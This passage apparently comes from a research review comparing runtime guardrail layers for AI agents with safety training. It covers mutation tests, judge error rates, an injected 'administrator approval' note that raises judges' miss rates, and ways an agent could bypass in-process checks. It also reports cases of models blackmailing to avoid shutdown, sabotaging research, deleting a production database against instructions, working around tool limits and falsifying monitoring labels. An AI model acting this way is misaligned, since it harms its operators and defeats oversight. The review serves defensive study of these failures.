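*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) reports a large mutation test of Oathpost, a guardrail layer that Shaw built. Oathpost evaluates every call with two separately written policy engines and returns no decision if they disagree. Shaw made 350 mutants, each with a small change to the engines or the code they share. Of the mutants that loaded, 66% made the engines disagree on at least one test case, and 25% passed every test. Some of those that passed don't change the program's behaviour, so 25% is an upper limit on the share of faults that the tests would miss. Five mutants in the shared code changed both engines in the same way, so the engines still agreed, and Shaw could detect the faults only by comparing the results with a written correct answer.

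Oathpost can intercept calls at four places: inside the agent's program, at a gateway in front of the tools, at a web proxy, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Shaw sent 1,360 generated cases through all four and found a fault that the hand-written cases had missed. The hook could not process a whole number of $2^{53}$ (about nine quadrillion) or more, so it never checked the call against the policy. If the operator had set the layer to fail closed, it refused the call but left no record of the decision. If it was set to fail open, it did not stop the call and only increased a counter of missing records, so an agent could have escaped the policy by requesting that many search results.

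Tests that compare only verdicts also miss faults. In 217 cases, Shaw made the software lose one of the call's arguments on the way to the policy engines. In 97 of them, the verdict was still correct because the lost argument did not affect it, and the loss was visible only in the recorded request. On another call, the same fault could remove an argument that matters, such as the amount of a transfer.

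Tests that only check whether the agent finished its task are particularly poor at detecting deleted restrictions. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) altered ten systems in which several agents pass work to each other. In one system, an agent that answers common questions may not change a customer's seat. If someone deletes that restriction, the agent still answers questions as well as before, so most tests still pass. Across 1,084 altered versions, the best of three ordinary test suites detected 56% of the changes, counting a change as detected if a forbidden tool call exposed it. A reference suite that tested every connection and restriction detected 100%. The ordinary suites did worst on deleted restrictions, detecting 19% to 28% of them.

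The software that checks a policy can also have gaps. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a program that turns written access policies into formal ones and verifies the result. Testing the verifier with eight kinds of deliberate error, such as a permission that no sentence in the policy supports, revealed a gap that its developers had missed when they released it. The test takes about 18 seconds per set of policies and needs no language model.

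Another safeguard that takes little effort is to write the same check twice. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) used a program to label policy violations in recorded runs of τ-bench. A second program, written independently using the policy text, revealed that the first had matched tool calls to their results by an identifier that most runs reuse. The first program had therefore paired some completed actions with the results of unrelated ones, and any guardrail measured against its labels would have got a slightly wrong score.

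### What a test report should state

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reporting tests of guardrail layers. A report should give:

1. the language of the policy, the facts that the gate can look up, and the data it trusts, such as the clock;
2. the miss rate and false-block rate at the threshold in use;
3. whether the agent can tell that the layer has blocked it, with paired runs that could reveal a change in its behaviour;
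4. for any statistical guarantee, the cases behind the calibration, the reason to expect future cases to resemble them, and the allowance for an attacker.

The list of available facts would have drawn attention to the summary in Im's gates before the experiment began, because a reader who learns that the gate receives 800 characters of each message can ask how long the messages are.

A single figure such as the AUC can't replace the two error rates, because it doesn't determine the tradeoff between them. A bank might need at most 5% misses and at most 10% false blocks, and two judges can have the same AUC even if only one meets that requirement. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) shows how much the error rates depend on the threshold. Its guards rate the severity of each call by level. When one guard blocked only calls at level 4, 19.6% of attacks succeeded and it wrongly blocked 3.6% of harmless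 episodes. When it blocked everything from level 2 up, based on the same ratings, those rates changed to 3.2% and 14.6%. The threshold can also change which guard looks better. Of two improved versions, one let through fewer attacks when fewer severity levels led to a block, and the other let through very slightly fewer when more levels did.

The standard includes paired runs because a block can change what an agent does next, as Ray's own reruns suggested. Reddy et al. and Im both ran the same tasks with and without gates, so their results include this effect. Tests that replay fixed calls, like most of Shaw's, do not measure it.

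The allowance for an attacker matters because calibration on ordinary cases assumes that nobody is trying to fool the judge. Ray added a 16-token note claiming an administrator's prior approval to the text that judges read, and left everything else the same. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Suppose an operator has calibrated a judge so that at most a share $\delta$ of episodes contains a missed violation. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ at any threshold, and an episode has $H$ steps, Ray proves that

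$$\Pr(\text{unsafe episode}) \le \min\{1,\ \delta + H\eta\}.$$

With a target of 5%, ten steps and an $\eta$ of 2 percentage points, the limit is 25%. With an $\eta$ of 20 points, the smallest of the eight increases, the limit reaches 100% after five steps, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

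## Guardrail layers compared with safety training

Tests of guardrail layers keep the agent fixed and vary the software around it. Safety training changes the model itself so that it proposes fewer harmful actions. The developer usually does this training before the operator of, for example, a payments assistant receives the model.

### What safety training changes

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every candidate token a score. If $z_a$ is the score of candidate $a$ after the text $x$, the chance that $a$ comes next is

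$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Safety training adjusts the weights that produce the score $z_a$ for each action $a$, which changes the action's probability. It can make a forbidden transfer extremely unlikely, but $e^{z_a}$ is never zero, so some probability remains unless other software removes the option. The probability also depends on the input $x$, which includes whatever the agent has just read, so a transfer that is very unlikely in an ordinary conversation may be quite likely after the agent reads a planted instruction.

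Developers combine several methods of safety training. With human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes the first model more likely to produce replies like those. Developers can also write down principles, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, and train the model on documents that discuss them. Or they can train it on example conversations in which the model behaves well, with or without an explanation of why.

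### Which training carries over to new situations

Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal or avoid a shutdown by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Models from several developers sometimes did it. Anthropic's later paper *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's failures largely to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools.

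Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different datasets, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies in which it also explains its ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
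| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data looks least like the tests, since the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. It still worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, where training on near-copies of the tests had not reduced misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but that score made it look safer than it was. In unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

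The quality of the explanations seems to matter a lot. To make the advice data, Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

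These tests measure serious misconduct, so the results are weak evidence about routine compliance with a company's policy. For example, an agent that refuses to blackmail anyone may still misread a fare rule. Kutasov and colleagues also caution that Opus 4.5's score of zero on the dilemmas does not guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere.

Two other results are encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten measured failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour broadly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the core results on one open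 model but got much weaker results on the other models they tried, perhaps because their training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

It is also unclear how long the gains last, because developers' later training on coding and other tasks could erode them. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but the later training also targeted harmless behaviour. Anthropic did not test whether the gains from the automated researchers' methods would persist after extensive training on other tasks.

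Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results above, where training on some data generalised and training on other data did not. But a developer apparently can't tell whether its training has generalised without testing the model in situations far from the training data. Anthropic also published case studies in July 2026 in which frontier models from several developers assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. These cases show that such failures still occur, but they don't measure how often.

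Anthropic fully controls its models' training, but it still added a runtime check. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it finds one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The comparison point by point

| | Fixed checks | Judge | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
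| Guarantee | Holds for every call, if the facts are right and no path avoids the check | An estimated miss rate | An estimated rate of bad proposals |
| Unforeseen cases | Only through a default, such as blocking whatever no rule permits | Some, if the policy text applies | Some, but hard to predict |
| Changing a rule | Edit the rule and retest it | Edit the prompt and recalibrate | New data, more training, and new tests of the whole model |
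| Evidence for an auditor | The rule, facts and verdict for each call | A verdict, sometimes with a score or reason | Test results for the model |
| Effect on usefulness | Wrong blocks, but sometimes useful corrections | The same, plus delay | Possible over-refusal, but fewer calls to block |
| Model's cooperation | Not needed to stop a call | Not needed, though the agent may mislead the judge | Needed |

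To see how far apart the guarantees are, suppose a trained agent makes no forbidden transfer in 1,000 test tasks. The operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, because

$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05.$$

That is a good result, but a 0.3% rate would still mean 300 forbidden transfers at 100,000 tasks a year. The estimate also holds only if the year's tasks resemble the test tasks, while a working daily cap applies however the agent behaves.

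Safety training has the advantage in cases that no rule covers. Suppose the user tells the payments assistant to send 2,000 dollars to an official and to email the accountant that it was a consulting fee. The transfer is under the cap, access is still in force, and the accountant is on the approved list. Both calls pass every gate, so only the model's own refusal could stop the bribe. The July case studies give reason not to rely on that refusal, but it would be even less reliable without training.

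Rules are much easier to change in a guardrail layer than through safety training. To lower the cap from 10,000 dollars to 5,000, the operator edits one number and reruns a few tests. The operator usually rents the model and can't retrain it. When the developer upgrades the model, the agent's behaviour may improve without any work by the operator. The operator then has to recalibrate the judge on the new agent's actions, but the cap works as before.

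An auditor can look up the rule and the facts behind a gate's decision, but training leaves no record of why a particular payment went through. The agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute for that record and may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

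Safety training and guardrail layers can help each other keep agents useful. When an agent proposes a permitted call the first time, the layer doesn't have to block it and the customer avoids a delay. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the automated researchers' training largely preserved general capability. This offers some reassurance that safety training need not make agents much less useful, but it doesn't test whether they finish customers' tasks.

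#### When the model does not cooperate

A guardrail layer is independent of the model's cooperation only if the agent can't reach the layer or go around it. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, point out that many guardrails run inside the agent's own program. If the agent can execute Python code there, that code can replace the function that does the checking. They therefore distinguish training-time alignment, inference-time alignment (prompts, filters and guardrail libraries) and execution-time alignment, which a separate program enforces when the agent acts. They set four requirements for that program:

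1. It runs as its own process, and the agent can't change its code, settings or stored data.
2. It is on the only path from the agent to the action, so the agent has no choice about calling it.
3. If it fails, the action does not run. If it is missing at startup, the agent does not start.
4. Every allowed action leaves a signed record that outsiders can verify, and the chain of records depends on a key that the program does not hold.

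The first two closely match the 1972 Anderson panel's requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. The fourth addresses a monitor that has been compromised and allows everything, because an outsider can work out what each decision should have been. It covers only allowed actions, so an operator who wants to find wrongful blocks also needs a record of blocked actions.

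The requirement about paths matters in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude worked around restrictions, including limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Dobrin and Chmiel make the software they describe, and they recorded no successful bypass in tests against an attacker they designed. They acknowledge that the software does not filter text, prevent outages, or stop an operator who signs a malicious policy. A customer-service agent could still misstate a bill with all four requirements met.

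### The case for access control

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, argues that prompts and training can guide a model but can't enforce a policy. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo calls this kind of instruction "Pretty Please" enforcement. Anyone can write any rule into a prompt, where it looks enforced but is only a request.

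Baracaldo's argument depends on distinguishing concrete policies from fuzzy ones, and hard enforcement, which uses fixed code, from soft enforcement, which uses a model. "Remove Social Security numbers" is concrete enough for a pattern matcher to enforce. "Prevent sycophancy", meaning excessive agreement with the user, is fuzzy, and only soft methods exist for it. Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement for fuzzy policies but objects to it where a hard mechanism was available, as with the database.

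One analogy compares a model to a doughnut, with the hole representing the model's errors and its weakness to attacks. Safety training shrinks the hole, but no known method closes it, and the trained model is still only one layer of defence. For the same reason, Baracaldo advises against using a model to guard itself.

The evidence for guardrail layers is strong when the rules are concrete. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both broke enforceable rules that were in their instructions, and gates still blocked forbidden changes that GPT-5.2 attempted. The deletion of a database is only one incident, but withholding permission to delete would have been an easy way to prevent it.

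The position is less useful for deciding how much protection a rule needs. A soft mechanism can work almost as well as hard enforcement when nobody is attacking it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, an explicit notice that an approval had lapsed stopped nearly all unauthorised changes by the three strongest models. Hard enforcement can also be consistently wrong, as Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate was. An operator choosing between the two therefore has to compare their error rates and the consequences of those errors.

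### The case for three required layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) base their argument on when information becomes available. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

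- The first layer compares the plan with the instructions and rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or enters a room during a rest period.
- The second uses current information about the building. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so it blocks that visit.
- The third operates while the robot moves, and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

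No amount of care in the first layer could reveal the resident in the corridor. If $U$, $O$ and $F$ are the events that the three layers' guarantees hold, the probability that the whole task is safe is

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = \Pr(U)\,\Pr(O \mid U)\,\Pr(F \mid U, O) \;\ge\; \Pr(U) + \Pr(O) + \Pr(F) - 2.$$

If each of the three guarantees holds 99% of the time, the task is safe at least 97% of the time, even if the failures are related. Each layer covers a different danger, so the layers don't back each other up as two judges of the same email would. If one guarantee holds only 90% of the time, the task can't be safe more than 90% of the time.

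Software guardrails also need checks at different times, because some information only becomes available later. The payments assistant's layer can check the policy before the call and the revocation bit just before the commit, but it can only check afterwards whether the bank paid once or twice. The approvals that lapsed between check and action are good evidence that a single early check is not enough. Training can't fill this gap, because it can't supply information about a revocation that hasn't happened yet.

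The case for exactly three layers is less convincing. The third layer mostly concerns physical movement, which a payments assistant doesn't have. Bensalem and colleagues also say that a single component covering all three dangers would have to reproduce the three stages internally, so the conclusion depends partly on what counts as a layer. An operator can accept that checks must happen at several times without dividing them into these three layers.

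The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones, so standard methods that assume independent samples don't apply, and a new model requires new estimates. If the layers share a language model, one fault may affect several of them. The authors acknowledge these problems, and also that a layer that blocks everything would count as safe. They think learned safety complements their layers but doubt that it can replace them, because a safety-critical system needs certification. Their argument therefore supports adding checks to a trained model, but not skipping the training.

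### The case for judgment

By contrast, Bandara and colleagues argue in *Think Before You Act* (a separate work from the JevAct paper of the same title) that governance should be part of how an agent reasons, and that filtering its actions from outside is not enough. Before every consequential action, their agent consults rules at four levels: the whole organisation, the workflow, the agent's role and the particular situation. It then proceeds, corrects its plan or asks a person.

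The best argument for this is that many duties were never meant to be formulas. In Hong and colleagues' study, the requirements that were hard to express in code included staying neutral and recognising when a customer had asked for compensation. A model can read such rules as written. Rules also conflict in unforeseen ways. Baracaldo, who favours hard enforcement, gives the example of an agent that is forbidden to send email but should alert an emergency contact when a user is in danger.

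Bandara and colleagues also appeal to psychology. People follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them than when they comply only under surveillance, so agents that reason about rules should comply more reliably too. But Bandara and colleagues concede that a language model doesn't internalise these rules and instead reads them afresh each time, so it lacks the feature that was supposed to make compliance reliable. They also concede that the model's verdicts vary between runs and that an attacker can manipulate them. By Baracaldo's classification, this approach is still a well-organised request in a prompt.

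The training experiments support the position better than the analogy does. Training on reasons changes the weights, and in Kutasov and colleagues' tests it carried over to situations where training on correct behaviour alone did not. The evidence for self-review at run time is weaker. In Kang and colleagues' airline tests, GPT 5.4 gained little from reviewing its own calls. A separate instance did better by only four tasks out of 50, which may be due to chance.

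Some exceptions that seem to need judgment can be written as rules. For example, hospitals have "break-the-glass" policies, which Baracaldo describes as letting an emergency doctor open a patient's chart without being the patient's primary physician. A program can check that the doctor is on duty in the emergency department and treating this patient, but it can't decide whether an unusual request from another ward is equally urgent.

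Advocates of access control and advocates of model judgment both accept that a model must handle the fuzzy rules. They therefore disagree only about the rules between the fuzzy and the clear-cut, such as paying compensation only to customers who ask for it. Code that requires an exact word will refuse some valid claims, and a model will sometimes pay when it shouldn't. The choice depends on which mistake is worse, and an airline might reasonably choose differently from a bank.

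### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured training and a guardrail layer separately and together on the same model. Comparing an old model with a new one doesn't isolate the effect of training. In Hong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 broke enforceable airline rules less than half as often as GPT-4o, but it also completed nearly twice as many tasks. Better safety training might explain the drop in violations, or GPT-5 might be better at reading a long policy. Kutasov and colleagues varied the training of a given model but used no guardrail layer, and the studies of gates did not vary training.

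A proper test would need four versions of one agent. The figures here are invented and show the share of tasks in which a violation takes effect.

| | No gate | Gate with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 20% | 2% |
| With safety training | 5% | ? |

The gate in the first row stops 90% of violations. If it also stopped 90% of the trained agent's violations, the missing figure would be 0.5%. A figure of 1.5% would mean that the gate stopped only 70% of them, and an operator who multiplied the separate results would underestimate the risk by a factor of three. The gate could well do worse on the trained agent's violations, because training may remove the obvious ones and leave those that a similar model also has trouble recognising.

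The test would be less informative about fixed checks, because both figures in the gate column would be zero for a correctly coded rule. The number of tasks each agent completed would be the more interesting measurement.

Reliably distinguishing 0.5% from 1.5% would take roughly 1,500 runs of each version, and Reddy and colleagues' main airline comparison had 250. Removing only the safety training would be harder. Developers often teach a model to follow instructions and to behave safely in the same stage, so a model without that stage might break a policy because it can't follow instructions. Outside researchers also rarely have access to the weights of leading models.

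Kutasov and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem. In some of their experiments, the models shared a base model and general chat data, and differed only in whether they were first trained on the documents and stories about good conduct. Researchers could test such a pair on tasks with a written policy, with and without the same gate.
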